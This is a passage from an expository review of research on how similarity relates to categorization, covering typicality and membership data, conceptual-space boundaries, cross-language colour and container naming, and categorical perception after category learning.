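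People may also hold both standards at once. Tobia et al. (2017) used Twin Earth cases, based on the philosopher Hilary Putnam's story of a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. They found that people use two opposing criteria for category membership, only one of which depends on deep causal properties, and that context affects how people categorize. Philosophers usually expect people to say that the liquid is not water. If people do use two criteria, even one person may not have a single answer to whether something "really" belongs to a category.

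The shapes from Liège count against the claim that dissociations require theories, because the legs did not cause anything and students had no explanation for them. A simple rule was enough to produce the dissociation, but it is less clear whether the students needed a rule in any sense that excludes similarity. Hahn and Chater (1998) warn that rule-based and similarity-based accounts are both so varied that experiments on them are difficult to interpret. Nosofsky and Johansen, in *Exemplar-based accounts of “multiple-system” phenomena in perceptual categorization*, use a single exemplar model to reinterpret many results that look like rule use.

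Attention weights can explain the judgements about the shapes in the same way, if people give more weight to the legs when they categorize and more to the tops when they judge similarity. The experiment therefore counts against a fixed metric, but not against one whose weights change with the task.

Thibaut and Dupont argued in 1997 that similarity and categorization rely on the same process, applied to different features or with different weights. By 2002, writing with Anselme about the same data, they were instead emphasising that existing similarity models could not explain the result. In those models, learning the categories shifts attention to the legs, and nothing shifts it back to the tops when people judge similarity.

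They also suggested that the missing mechanism might be a preference for different features in each task. People would favour features that predict the category perfectly when they categorize, and the most conspicuous features when they judge similarity without a particular purpose. This makes the reweighting view easier to test, because the dissociation should disappear if the legs are more conspicuous than the tops.

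### Variable categories without rules

The pizza result has a simpler explanation, without a theory or a rule. People know that pizzas vary in size much more than quarters do, and a model that uses this knowledge can favour pizza over quarter as the category.

Suppose that sizes in each category follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The relative probability of finding a member of size x is then

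exp(−(x − μ)²/(2σ²))/σ

In an invented example, quarters have a mean diameter of 1 inch with a standard deviation of 0.05, and pizzas have a mean of 12 inches with a standard deviation of 3. A 3-inch object is 2 inches from the average quarter and 9 inches from the average pizza, so by plain distance it is closer to quarters. But it is 40 standard deviations from the average quarter and only 3 from the average pizza, so it is far more likely to be a pizza. If both categories are equally common, the boundary between them is at about 1.23 inches, well below the 6.5-inch midpoint between the two averages.

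A 1984 experiment by Fried and Holyoak seemed to show that people use variability in this way. People learned two categories of checkerboard patterns, one more variable than the other. They put some new patterns in the variable category even though these were closer to the other category's prototype. However, a variable category is more likely to have a few members near any given new pattern, so an exemplar model could predict the same choices.

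Stewart and Chater, in *The Effect of Category Variability in Perceptual Categorization*, used circles with a dot on the edge to distinguish between the two accounts. The dot's position had a standard deviation of 11 degrees in one category and 28 degrees in the other. The critical circle lay exactly halfway between the nearest members of the two categories. An exemplar model puts this circle in the less variable category, whose members are closer to it on average, whereas a model that fits a bell curve to each category puts it in the more variable one.

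The 64 students did both, depending on how they had learned. Some saw the training circles one at a time, and others saw them all together on a page. Half of each group also got a hint that one category was more spread out.

| Training circles | Chose the variable category, no hint | Chose the variable category, with hint |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 25% | 37% |
| All together | 51% | 74% |

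This may explain why Smith and Sloman needed people to think aloud. Variability affects the choice mostly when people notice it, and explaining a choice between a quarter and a pizza probably draws attention to it. But Stewart and Chater computed similarity from the positions of the dots instead of asking people to judge it, so they showed that category choices can change, but not that they can change while judged similarity stays the same.

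Neither model explained how individual people responded in Stewart and Chater's later experiments with rectangles and ellipses. In one, the researchers moved the most distant members of the variable category even further out. Both models predict that this should have almost no effect on how people classify items between the categories, and on average it had none. But 19 of the 32 participants changed their answers significantly, 15 towards the less variable category and four away from it. People are sensitive to variability, but they don't all respond to it in the same way.

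Variability cannot explain the other dissociations either. It does not distinguish a mutated bird from a maturing one, and the two categories of shapes from Liège had the same mixture of common and rare tops.

### What people take "similar" to mean

When people's similarity and category judgements disagree, this is evidence that the two rest on different metrics only if people understood the similarity question as the experimenter intended. Goodman argued that "similar" means little until someone specifies in what respect, and these experimenters usually let participants choose the respect themselves. Many participants may have taken "similar" to mean "looks like".

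The effects of small changes in wording support this suspicion. Ahn and Dennis's dissociation disappeared when they told people to consider all the available information before judging similarity. Goldstone found the same with Rips's animal stories. Charles Kalish reduced or removed the difference between typicality and category ratings by asking people to answer from a biological point of view.

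One interpretation is that people have a single sense of similarity that includes causes and ancestry, and that the usual question about similarity measures only the visible part. Hampton's *Similarity and Categorization* gives the example of two mushrooms that look alike, one delicious and the other deadly. A cook should give great weight to any subtle mark that separates them, and by that measure they are not similar at all.

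Alternatively, the new instructions may have changed the task. People told to consider everything, or to think like a biologist, may decide what the animal is and then report that decision as a similarity judgement. Agreement between the two answers would then not be evidence of how people categorize. Braisby rejects this possibility because, if instructions do not determine which judgement people make, no earlier experiment can be trusted either. That consequence is uncomfortable, but it does not show that the possibility is false.

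Experimenters could measure similarity without using the word, for example through confusions or memory errors, and then check whether the measure follows appearance or category. The animal stories do not allow this, because people cannot confuse two creatures that exist only in a description. The wording of the category question is also a problem. Rips asked which kind an animal was more likely to be, which implies that it must be one or the other and that some facts are missing. Hampton notes that this rules out the answer a similarity theorist would often give, that the creature is a borderline case and no further facts would settle it.

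### How often ordinary categories disagree

A reliable dissociation in unusual cases would not show how people make everyday judgements, such as whether a tomato is a fruit. Hampton therefore reanalysed data that Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg had published in 1978 on categories such as furniture, fish and sport. One group had rated how typical items were of each category, and another had judged, yes or no, whether they belonged to it. Because the groups were separate, no participant could have tried to make the two answers differ.

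Across 482 items in 17 categories, typicality correlated at 0.89 with the proportion of people who accepted the item. After a correction for differences between the lists, typicality predicted about 86% of the variance in membership. Obvious cases, such as whether a car is an animal, account for some of this fit. Among the 324 items that between 5% and 95% of people accepted, the correlation was 0.85, which leaves more than a quarter of the variance unexplained.

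The fit varied a lot between categories. In the borderline region, the correlation was 0.98 for birds but only 0.68 for fish. For items of middling typicality, the share of people who accepted them as fish ranged from 20% to 90%.

Hampton found 36 items that departed clearly from the general trend. Fewer people than expected from typicality accepted whales, porpoises and seals as fish, and more than expected accepted tomatoes and olives as fruit. These exceptions resemble the laboratory dissociations, since people seem to give appearance more weight when judging typicality than when judging membership.

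Other exceptions are less of a problem for similarity-based accounts of categorization. People gave low typicality ratings to unfamiliar animals such as the hydra, perhaps because they knew little about them except that they were animals. They rated orange juice as a more typical fruit than its membership would suggest, probably because they associate juice with fruit. When 20 students at the University of Chicago rated all the items for such properties, their ratings helped predict which items would depart from the trend.

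The high correlation is good evidence that similarity and membership usually go together, but it does not show that people use similarity to decide membership. Typicality is not quite the same as similarity, as the different answers in Rips's pizza experiment suggest. Hampton also points out that asking how typical something is assumes that it belongs to the category. People may rate a robin as typical partly because they have already decided that it is a bird.

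Typicality also mispredicted membership in different ways for biological and artificial categories. For animals, the exceptions depended on whether people thought an item was a member only "technically speaking", or technically not a member. Hampton found no such effect for artefacts, but it mattered whether the item also belonged to a competing category, as a knife can be a tool, a weapon or a kitchen utensil. Fewer people accepted a refrigerator as furniture than its typicality predicted, perhaps because they would rather call it an appliance. Predicting people's answers about objects like these requires knowing which other names are available, as well as how similar the object is to one category.

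## Names and similarity across languages

English speakers divide seats mainly by how many people they hold, into chairs and sofas, while Chinese speakers separate hard seats from upholstered ones. If names follow similarity, either the two groups judge the similarity of seats differently, or the same judgements are compatible with more than one set of names. No experimenter taught people these categories, so the categories avoid the main weakness of the shapes from Liège. Researchers have compared names with similarity mostly for colours, where a shared similarity map predicts names fairly well, and for household containers, where it often does not.

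### Regions around prototypes

Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces gives an unusually exact account of how a metric could set the boundaries. In a conceptual space, distances represent similarity and each concept is a region. If every category has a prototype, the category of prototype pᵢ can be the set of points that lie no closer to any other prototype:

v(pᵢ) = {p : d(p, pᵢ) ≤ d(p, pⱼ) for every other prototype pⱼ}

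Mathematicians call this region a Voronoi cell.

In an invented example, the typical bottle lies at (0, 0) and the typical jug at (8, 4). With Euclidean distance, the boundary is the straight line 2x + y = 10, which crosses the line between the prototypes at its midpoint and at a right angle. With city-block distance, the boundary runs straight up at x = 6 until y = 0, slopes up and to the left until (2, 4), and then runs straight up at x = 2.

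Three containers at (5, 0), (3, 4) and (1, 8) lie on the Euclidean boundary, so each could be either a bottle or a jug. By city-block distance, the first is 5 from the bottle and 7 from the jug, and the last is 9 from the bottle and 11 from the jug, so both are bottles. The middle one is 7 from the bottle and 5 from the jug, so it is a jug.

Changing the attention weights rotates the Euclidean boundary but keeps it straight, as with the semicircles. The point halfway between the prototypes, (4, 2), stays on the boundary whatever the weights are. If speakers of some language firmly called the container at that point a bottle, reweighting alone could not explain it, though a bias towards the word "bottle" could.

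With Euclidean distance, Voronoi cells are always convex, which means that anything between two members of a category is also a member. The city-block example breaks this rule, because the jug at (3, 4) lies halfway between two bottles. José Hernández-Conde argued in 2016 that the theory's convexity requirement is unjustified. Gärdenfors replies in *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces* that he proposed convexity as an empirical hypothesis and never held that all categories are Voronoi cells. "Long" and "short", for example, have no prototypes but still correspond to convex regions. He also accepts that prototypes by themselves imply something weaker than convexity, namely that anything between a member and the prototype is a member.

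The claim that categories are convex can be tested only to the extent that the dimensions of the space are fixed in advance. Hernández-Conde pointed out that swans are black or white, with nothing in between. Gärdenfors answers that colour does not help to determine what counts as a swan, and that explorers who found a yellow bird like a swan in every other way would have called it a swan. This is probably true of swans, but if theorists could drop a dimension whenever a category had a gap along it, they would never find a counterexample to convexity.

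### Degrees of blue

Colour is the natural place to test the theory, because colour scientists had already built maps in which distance roughly matches perceived difference. CIELAB, one such map, describes each colour with three coordinates, one for lightness and two that together give hue and saturation.

Douven, Wenmackers and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Graded Membership*, used such a space to predict how blue or green people would judge intermediate shades to be. They observe that no single shade is the best red because many are equally good, so each colour has a prototypical region instead of a point. To find the boundary, they pick one point from each region, draw the Voronoi cells, and repeat this for every possible choice of points. Together, the resulting boundaries form a thick band. A shade's degree of blueness is the share of choices that put it on the blue side, an idea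 adapted from the semanticists Hans Kamp and Barbara Partee.

In an invented one-dimensional example, typical blues lie between 0 and 2 and typical greens between 8 and 10. The midpoint between a typical blue and a typical green can then fall anywhere from 4 to 6, depending on which two shades are chosen. A shade at 3 is fully blue although it is not a typical blue, just as crimson is fully red although scarlet is more typical. If all choices are equally likely, a shade at 4.5 is blue to degree 0.875, one at 5 to degree 0.5, and one at 5.5 to degree 0.125.

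In three experiments, Douven and colleagues located the typical blues and greens and asked people how blue or green the shades in between were. The judgements supported the predicted degrees. This is good evidence that the distances used to describe similarity also describe how one category gives way to the next. However, the evidence covers only two neighbouring colours, and the theory requires the locations of the typical blues and greens as inputs. Someone who had the map of colour similarity but knew no English could not have predicted a boundary between blue and green.

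### Dividing colours as well as possible

Some languages have no boundary between green and blue. In Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, one colour word covers most of what English speakers call green and blue, and another covers part of green, yellow and orange. But colour vocabularies resemble each other more than we would expect by chance. Brent Berlin and Paul Kay argued in 1969 that languages draw their basic colour terms from a common set of eleven and add them in a roughly fixed order. The World Color Survey later recorded how speakers of 110 languages in non-industrialised societies named 330 colour chips.

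In 2007 Terry Regier, Kay and Naveen Khetarpal proposed that the metric might explain these regularities without anyone having to specify the prototypes. Their idea was that a good set of categories puts similar colours together and keeps dissimilar ones apart. Jraissati and Douven (2017), in *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?*, set out the details. The similarity of two chips at CIELAB distance d is exp(−0.001 × d²), and the well-formedness of a set of categories is

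W = Σ sim(x, y) over pairs in the same category + Σ (1 − sim(x, y)) over pairs in different categories

The similarity of two chips is 0.90 when they are 10 units apart and 0.08 when they are 50 units apart. If their similarity is above 0.5, which happens when they are less than about 26 units apart, they add more to W in the same category than in different ones.

For four chips in a row at positions 0, 10, 40 and 50, W is 4.92 if the first two form one category and the last two another, and 3.32 if the first chip is alone and the other three are together. With 330 chips there are 54,285 pairs and far too many possible groupings to check, so Regier and colleagues sorted the chips at random into three, four, five or six categories, then moved each chip in turn to whichever category raised W most, until no move helped. They used 20 random starts for each number of categories and kept the best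 result. The best W rose from 39,839 for three categories to 47,063 for six, and the categories closely resembled those of some real languages.

This works only because colour space has an uneven shape. People can see very saturated reds and yellows but no equally saturated blues and greens, so the chips form a surface with bulges and dents. If the surface were a perfect sphere, rotating the categories around it would not change the score.

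Regier and colleagues used the same reasoning to test real languages. They shifted all of a language's categories together along the 40 hue columns of the colour chart, keeping their shape, a procedure they called rotation. Any tidy set of categories will have a fairly high W, but if a language's boundaries fit the shape of colour space, W should be highest with no shift. This was true for the great majority of languages. Jraissati and Douven repeated the test on the 15 surveyed languages with six colour terms. W was highest with no shift for 13 of them, and with a shift of one column for another.

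The rotation test shows that the position of the boundaries is not arbitrary, but not that languages come close to the best possible division. Jraissati and Douven also made 1,000 random six-category systems by choosing six random points in colour space and assigning each chip to the nearest point, which produces Voronoi cells around arbitrary prototypes. On average, the real languages had a higher W than 654 of these systems, which is better than chance but still leaves about a third of the random systems with a higher W.

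### Eleven categories

Regier and colleagues had searched for optimal systems of up to six colour categories, but languages such as English, Arabic and Japanese have eleven basic colour terms. Jraissati and Douven searched for the best eleven categories and compared them with the names that French speakers gave the same chips. The optimal system has no red category, and splits the colours that the French call "rouge" between an orange category and a dark purple one. It also has separate categories for cyan and teal, which French speakers divide between green and blue.

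| Test | Languages with six terms | French, with eleven terms |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations with a higher W than the real system | None for 13 of 15 languages | 10 of 39 |
| Random systems with a lower W than the real system | 654 of 1,000 on average | At most 159 of 1,000 |
| Random systems that resemble the optimum more than the real system does | 104 to 199 of 1,000, depending on the measure | 447 to 750 of 1,000, depending on the measure |

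The criterion would still fail with a better search for the optimum, because French scores worse than ten shifted versions of itself whatever the optimum looks like. The argument is weaker in using French to represent all languages with eleven colour terms. To get eleven terms, the researchers dropped the words for burgundy and salmon, which many French speakers use. They also used a map that shows only the most common name for each chip. This can hide disagreement among speakers, and a boundary on the map may not match that of any one speaker. In *The color communication game*, Brown and Lindsey (2023) start from the "clear diversity" in how speakers of one language name colours. They had 70 pairs of English speakers and 63 pairs of Somali speakers guess which samples their partners had named.

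The optimal systems with seven, eight and nine categories matched real languages about as well as the one with six, and the sharp drop came at ten. This does not fit well with the idea that only white, black, red, green, yellow and blue are truly universal, though these six have long seemed special in people's experience of colour. Nor is the drop easily explained by W singling out a best system less clearly as the number of categories grows. Jraissati and Douven found that it did so least clearly at three categories, where a system with yellow-green in place of red scored almost as well. They suspect that contact between communities, common ancestry and cultural needs matter more in larger vocabularies. Vowels show a similar pattern. Spacing them as far apart as possible predicts the vowels of languages with three to six of them, but does worse for languages with more.

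The failure at eleven is also compatible with part of the fixed-metric view. French speakers might still call every chip by the name of the nearest French prototype. The metric would then set the boundaries once the prototypes were in place. The results rule out that similarity, combined with this criterion, also determines where the prototypes go.

### Colours that people need to mention

People may need to talk about some colours more than others. In *Color naming across languages reflects color use* (2017), Edward Gibson and colleagues measured how precisely colour words let a listener guess the colour that a speaker has in mind. Their measure for a colour c is its expected surprisal,

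S(c) = −Σ p(w|c) log p(c|w)

where p(w|c) is the probability that a speaker uses word w for the colour, and p(c|w) is the probability that a listener who hears w guesses the colour. If everyone uses one word for a chip, and that word covers four equally likely chips, the surprisal is 2 bits. If the word covers 16 chips, it is 4 bits. Across all 110 languages in the survey, Gibson and colleagues found that people communicated better about warm colours than cool ones. They also found that objects in photographs tended to be warmer in colour than their backgrounds, and concluded that colour words reflect which colours are useful.

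Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues showed in *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* that perception might explain much of why languages name warm colours more precisely. For each of 111 languages, they built an artificial vocabulary with the same number of terms by grouping 80 chips around centres in CIELAB, assigning each chip to its nearest centre. These vocabularies contained no information about communicative need, but they too were more precise for warm colours. When the researchers weighted colours by how often they appear in objects, the surprisal of the chips in real languages correlated at 0.73 with their surprisal in the artificial vocabularies. When they weighted all colours equally, the correlation was not significant until they left out the lightest and darkest chips, after which it was 0.57. Real languages were much more precise about light colours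 than the artificial vocabularies were.

That mismatch suggests that something besides perception is involved. Zaslavsky and colleagues therefore calculated how often people would have to mention each colour for their vocabulary to be as informative as possible. A light colour and a dark one had the greatest need, which the artificial vocabularies did not predict. They take this as a sign of communicative need beyond perceptual structure. The inference is reasonable but indirect, because they derived the need from the names. Anything else that shapes colour names, such as borrowing from a neighbouring language, would look like need in this calculation.

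*Efficient human-like semantic representations* (2018) replaces W with a trade-off between complexity, the amount of information that words carry about the speaker's intended colour, and accuracy, how well a listener can reconstruct that colour. An efficient vocabulary minimises complexity − β × accuracy, where β is the weight given to accuracy. The single number β can therefore describe the difference between a language with few colour terms and one with many. The surveyed languages come close to the theoretical limit, but artificial vocabularies with bell-shaped categories placed at random often come closer.

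Need can also mean how finely people have to distinguish colours, which is how *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* models it. In either sense, need can move a boundary while every distance between colours stays the same, so the similarity map alone would not show where the boundary lies. For example, if people often talk about ripe and unripe fruit, separate words for those colours are more useful to them, even if the colours look no more different to them than to anyone else.

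### Sixty containers

In the colour studies, researchers rarely ask speakers of each language how similar the colours look, and instead assume that one standard map of colour similarity fits everyone. Barbara Malt, Steven Sloman and colleagues compared naming and similarity directly across languages in 1999, using photographs of 60 household containers. Speakers of American English, Mandarin Chinese and Argentine Spanish named each container and also sorted the photographs into piles by overall similarity.

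Speakers of the three languages divided the containers very differently when naming them. English speakers mostly used seven names, Chinese speakers five and Spanish speakers fifteen. The most common Chinese name, "ping", covered 40 of the 60 containers, while the most common English one, "jar", covered 19. For each of the 1,770 possible pairs of containers, the researchers then looked at how often people put the two in one pile and how much the names they gave the two overlapped.

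| What the researchers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Sorting in one language with sorting in another | 0.91 to 0.94 |
| Names in one language with names in another | 0.35 to 0.55 |
| Sorting with names, English | 0.68 |
| Sorting with names, Chinese | 0.54 |
| Sorting with names, Spanish | 0.81 |
| Differences in sorting between two languages with differences in names | 0.10 to 0.26 |

People who name containers quite differently therefore see nearly the same similarities among them. This rules out the simplest way to keep names and similarity judgements tightly linked, which is to suppose that speakers of each language have their own sense of similarity that matches their names.

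The correlations of 0.54 to 0.81 are harder to interpret, because even if similarity determined names through a perfect Voronoi boundary, the correlation would be below 1. Very similar containers can have different names if a boundary falls between them, and a single category can include containers that are very different. If items are spread evenly along a line and a boundary in the middle determines every name, the distance between two items correlates at only 0.71 with whether their names differ. By that rough standard, the English result is about as high as it could be.

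Speakers of two languages could share a metric but have different prototypes, and would then put the category boundaries in different places. The low agreement on names therefore doesn't refute a shared metric either.

Whatever influences names besides similarity seems to be mostly peculiar to each language. If similarity were the only thing that connected two languages' names, the correlation between those names should be roughly the product of three numbers: the link between names and sorting in the first language, the agreement between the two languages on sorting, and the link between names and sorting in the second language. If the agreement on sorting is taken as 0.92 for every pair of languages, the product is 0.34 for English and Chinese (0.68 × 0.92 × 0.54), 0.40 for Chinese and Spanish, and 0.51 for English and Spanish. The actual correlations are similar, ranging from 0.35 to 0.55.

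The agreement on sorting containers is close but not complete. In *Similarity judgments reflect both language and cross-language tendencies*, Khetarpal, Majid, Malt, Sloman and colleagues (2010) questioned the idea of one universal space that each language divides in its own way. They found that people's similarity judgements reflect both their own language and tendencies common to many languages. This fits the small positive correlations in the last row of the table.

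### How a juice box gets its name

Malt and colleagues attributed the mismatch between names and similarity to the history of each language. The name "juice box", for a small drink carton with a straw attached, illustrates the processes they had in mind.

One process is chaining, in which people extend a name from a known object to a new one that resembles it, then from the new one to another, until the latest object may have little in common with the first. Suppose a typical box lies at 0 on a line and a typical bottle at 10. A company starts to sell juice in a carton at 4, which people call a box because the typical box is the nearest object they know. Later, a moulded plastic juice pack appears at 6. The nearest known object is now the carton, 2 away, so people call the pack a box too, although it is closer to the typical bottle (4 away) than to the typical box (6 away).

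If the plastic pack had come first, people would have called it a bottle, and they would have called the carton a bottle too when it arrived. The order in which companies invented the objects would have changed their names, even though the distances between the objects stayed the same. Each step in the chain follows similarity, so chaining does not require a second metric. But nobody could work out the names from the distances without also knowing the order.

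A name can also be set by convention and depend even less on similarity. If the manufacturer prints "juice box" on the packet, children learn the name along with the object and don't need to compare it with anything. Speakers of another language may learn a name that groups the same object with cans or bags.

In pre-emption, by contrast, an established name keeps a more general one from spreading. Once people have the name "juice box", they are less likely to call the object a bottle or a carton, even if those names would fit. In Argentina a baby's bottle has its own name, "mamadera", so people do not group it with the "botellas", whereas in English it is a kind of bottle. Pre-emption may also explain why people in McCloskey and Glucksberg's data hesitated to call refrigerators furniture. It affects which answer people choose and, like the added letters in Corter's last experiment, could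 do so without changing how similar any two objects look.

An exemplar model could accommodate these effects to some extent. If it stored a juice box that sits among the bottles, it would tend to call similar packs boxes too, which a single-prototype model could not do. It would still need, as input, the fact that people call the first one a box. The extra-information view predicts such conventions, though here the extra information is about the history of a word rather than what the object is made of or what caused it.

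### Why colours and containers differ

Malt and colleagues (2014) compare domains by how much structure the world already has for names to follow. Walking and running differ sharply in how the body moves, and names for them show common tendencies across languages. Joints similarly divide the body into parts. Colours vary continuously, so the common tendencies in naming them must come from something else, such as human vision. Containers fall between these extremes. Some form clear clusters, and the containers in a cluster tend to share a name within each language. Others fall outside any cluster, so history and convention can influence their names more.

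Colours also differ from containers in how they get their names. A new drink carton comes with a name and a place on the shelf, but nobody introduces a new region of colour space. Colours vary on only three dimensions, all visible in every chip, while containers vary in shape, material, size, contents and use. Two people could weigh these container features differently when they choose a name and still sort the photographs in much the same way.

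Some of the contrast may come from the methods. Researchers who study colour usually test whether a language's boundaries fit the map better than shifted or random ones, while Malt and colleagues calculated correlations across pairs. Colour names look less orderly on a stricter measure, an index where 1 means identical categories and 0 means chance agreement. The optimal six-colour system scored only 0.17 to 0.47 against the 15 languages with six terms. The 330 chips also cover colour space fairly evenly, whereas 60 containers from people's kitchens and bathrooms leave large gaps. A boundary that passes through a gap can move a long way before any name changes.

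### Names and concepts

An obvious objection is that a name is not a concept. Someone who calls 40 containers "ping" can presumably still tell a shampoo bottle from a jam jar. On this interpretation, Chinese, Spanish and English speakers share concepts of containers that follow similarity closely, and differ only in the names they give the containers. Malt and colleagues favoured this kind of distinction between what people know about objects and what they call them.

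It is hard to find evidence of people's concepts that doesn't come from either names or similarity. If sorting containers into piles reveals people's concepts, then similarity predicts concepts extremely well, but only because the same task measures both. Researchers could instead ask people which containers they would use to store soup, or how far they would extend a new fact about one container to the others, as in Marjieh and colleagues' question about enzymes. The answers might match the piles, the names or neither. Until someone collects them, the objection keeps the container results from counting against the fixed-metric view, but it doesn't support that view.

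The objection also applies where names do match similarity. If container names are a poor guide to concepts, the good fit between colour names and colour space is no evidence that colour concepts follow similarity. Still, naming is at least one real way people assign things to categories, and the driver at the stop sign and the shopper looking for a jug both depend on it.

### Cause and correlation

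Surveys record languages as they already are, so a match between names and similarity has several possible explanations. People may name things by how similar they are. They may also sort photographs partly by silently naming them, or find two colours easier to tell apart because the colours have different names. In the container study, sorting differed less between languages than naming did, which suggests that people did not sort mainly by name. But the study cannot show that similarity produces the names, because something else could affect both. For example, a shape that is good for pouring could lead people both to judge two jugs similar and to call them by one word.

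Languages are not independent cases, either. Related languages inherit words from a common ancestor, and neighbouring ones borrow them from each other, so 15 languages that pass the rotation test may provide less evidence than 15 independent ones would.

*Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* reports an experiment in which people learned artificial colour terms in chains, each person learning from the previous person's answers. Twenty of the chains began with random categories, which came to resemble those in the World Color Survey. Shifting the final categories along the hue columns made the match worse, so tidier categories alone do not explain the resemblance. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, simulated a similar process with neural networks,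 which settled on efficient colour vocabularies after repeated rounds of learning and communication.

The experimenters in the chain study chose the starting categories, so they could show that learning itself pushes colour terms towards the common patterns. But the learners already knew the colour words of their own language, and might have misremembered the artificial terms in ways that brought them closer to the familiar ones. The neural networks started without colour words, but their designers had given them a colour space and an objective that favoured precise communication within it.

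## How learning categories changes perceived similarity

Training studies can test whether sharing a name makes two jugs seem more alike, which surveys of names cannot do. The experimenter chooses a category boundary, teaches it to one group, and compares that group's similarity judgements with those of people who never learned it. In Tversky's experiments with faces and countries, similarity choices shifted with the other items shown. A change that outlasts the training would be harder to reconcile with a fixed metric than those shifts, because the distances between things would depend on which categories a person had learned.

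### Speech sounds and colours

Categorical perception means that people tell two things apart more easily when they belong to different categories than when they belong to the same one, even though the physical difference is the same. *Categorical perception* (Goldstone and Hendrickson, 2009) describes the classic demonstration. Alvin Liberman and colleagues made a series of equally spaced syllables running from "be" through "de" to "ge". Listeners' labels switched abruptly at two points in the series. In another task, listeners heard sounds A and B, then a sound X identical to one of them, and said which one it matched. Their accuracy peaked near the points where the labels changed.

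On the most extreme explanation, listeners remember only the labels. They pick the matching label if A and B sounded like different syllables, and guess if not. With two possible labels, the chance of a correct answer is then

P(correct) = [1 + (p₁ − p₂)²]/2

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the listener gives the first label to A and to B. If these are 0.9 and 0.1, the listener should be right 82% of the time. If they are 0.99 and 0.9, the figure is 50.4%, barely better than guessing. Real listeners usually beat these predictions, so they do hear some differences within a category. The predictions improve when listeners have to remember the sounds for longer, which suggests that labels last longer in memory than the details of a sound.

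A peak in sensitivity at a category boundary does not show that the category caused it. Four-month-old infants already hear differences better in the same regions where adults do, and the boundaries in languages may have formed where hearing was sharp before the categories existed. But learning also matters, since English speakers who practise a distinction from another language begin to show a peak at its boundary.

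The evidence on colour is similarly mixed. People are better at remembering which of two colours they have just seen if the colours belong to different categories, and the pattern differs between cultures with different colour categories. The effect is stronger in the left hemisphere in adults, but in the right hemisphere in infants who cannot yet talk. Goldstone and Hendrickson infer that language imposes its own categories on the left hemisphere instead of building on the categories infants already have.

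### Learning to sort squares, creatures and chicks

Goldstone (1994), in *Influences of categorization on perceptual discrimination*, taught people new categories and then tested how well they could tell the items apart. One experiment used 16 squares, with four sizes and four levels of brightness. Some people learned categories based on brightness, with the two darker levels in one category and the two lighter levels in the other. Others learned categories based on size. Both groups, and a control group with no category training, then saw pairs of squares and said whether the two were exactly the same.

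People became more accurate along the whole dimension they had sorted by, compared with the control group and with people who had sorted by the other dimension. The improvement was largest at the category boundary, between the second and third levels. An attention weight stretches a whole dimension evenly, so it could explain the general improvement but not the extra improvement at the boundary, which requires a map that stretches more in some places than in others.

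Livingston, Andrews and Harnad (1998), in *Categorical Perception Effects Induced by Category Learning*, asked people to rate the similarity of drawn creatures that resembled single-celled organisms. The creatures varied in hair length and head shape. "Gexes" had the four shorter hair lengths and a dent low on the head, and "Zofs" had the four longer ones and a dent higher up. Eight people learned the two categories before rating pairs from 1 (most similar) to 9 (least similar), and eight others rated pairs without training. The pairs within and across categories differed by the same number of steps, and the untrained group rated both kinds about equally similar, so the boundary was not visible before learning.

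A second version of the task was harder because Gexes and Zofs shared some hair lengths and head shapes. In another experiment, volunteers learned to tell male from female day-old chicks using 14 drawings of their genitalia. The researchers told them the drawings showed the larynxes of two monkey species, to keep them from using what they knew about sex differences. The table gives the learners' average rating minus the untrained group's, so a negative number means the learners found the items more alike.

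| Items | Within one category | Within the other | Across the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatures with separate features | −1.3 (Gex) | −1.8 (Zof) | +0.4 |
| Creatures with overlapping features | −1.3 (Gex) | −0.8 (Zof) | +0.3 |
| Chicks | −0.8 (male) | −1.2 (female) | −0.1 |

A shift of more than a point on a nine-point scale is large, and every within-category change except the −0.8 for overlapping Zofs was statistically significant. No change across the boundary was significant, but with groups this small, that is weak evidence that perceived similarity there stayed the same. The difference of 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.4, so the true change could be a whole point.

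Livingston and colleagues had ratings of every pair of chicks, so they could map their similarity. In a joint map of both groups, the shape of the central structure had a weight of 0.69 for learners and 0.59 for the untrained group, while another dimension had a weight of 0.33 for learners and 0.50 for the untrained group. This is what the reweighting view predicts. But separate maps of the two groups seemed to have different dimensions altogether, and the researchers suspected that a joint map understates how much learning changes.

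### Expansion and compression

Goldstone mostly found expansion, in which items on opposite sides of a category boundary become easier to tell apart. Livingston and colleagues found compression, in which members of the same category become more alike. Suppose four items lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, with the boundary between 1 and 2. If learning moves them to 0, 1, 3 and 4, the gap across the boundary doubles, which is expansion. If it moves them to 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2, the gaps within the categories halve, which is compression.

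Either way, the gap across the boundary ends up twice as large as the others. A researcher who tests people only after they have learned the categories therefore can't say which happened. Beale and Keil, for example, blended John Kennedy's face into Bill Clinton's and found strong categorical perception along the series. The effect was weaker with less familiar faces and absent with unknown ones, so it must come from learning. But they had no measurements from before people knew the faces.

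The answer can also depend on which pairs the researcher picks. If each category shrinks around its own centre, the four items move to 0.25, 0.75, 2.25 and 2.75. The average distance between members of different categories stays the same, but the two items nearest the boundary move apart.

Livingston and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the studies used different items. Goldstone's neighbouring squares were so alike that people often could not tell them apart, so learners had to get better at seeing small differences. The differences between the creatures were easy to see, so learners could succeed by ignoring some of them. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and the studies also used different tasks. Other experiments do not settle the question. Kurtz found only compression with simple drawings, Notman and colleagues (2005) and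 de Leeuw and colleagues (2016) found that categories became more distinct from each other, and Stevenage found both effects with photographs of identical twins.

Some attempts to change perceived similarity by teaching categories have had no effect. In 1965 Cross, Lane and Sheppard reported categorical perception in four people who had learned to call circles missing a narrow wedge "bub" and circles missing a wide wedge "gug". Livingston and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same kind of slide projector and the same four angles, from 42 to 54 degrees. None of their six participants learned the categories well enough, and none showed the effect. The original experimenters had shown the same four slides repeatedly, so their participants may have told the slides apart by specks of dust. Richardson had similar trouble teaching people to separate long lines from short ones.

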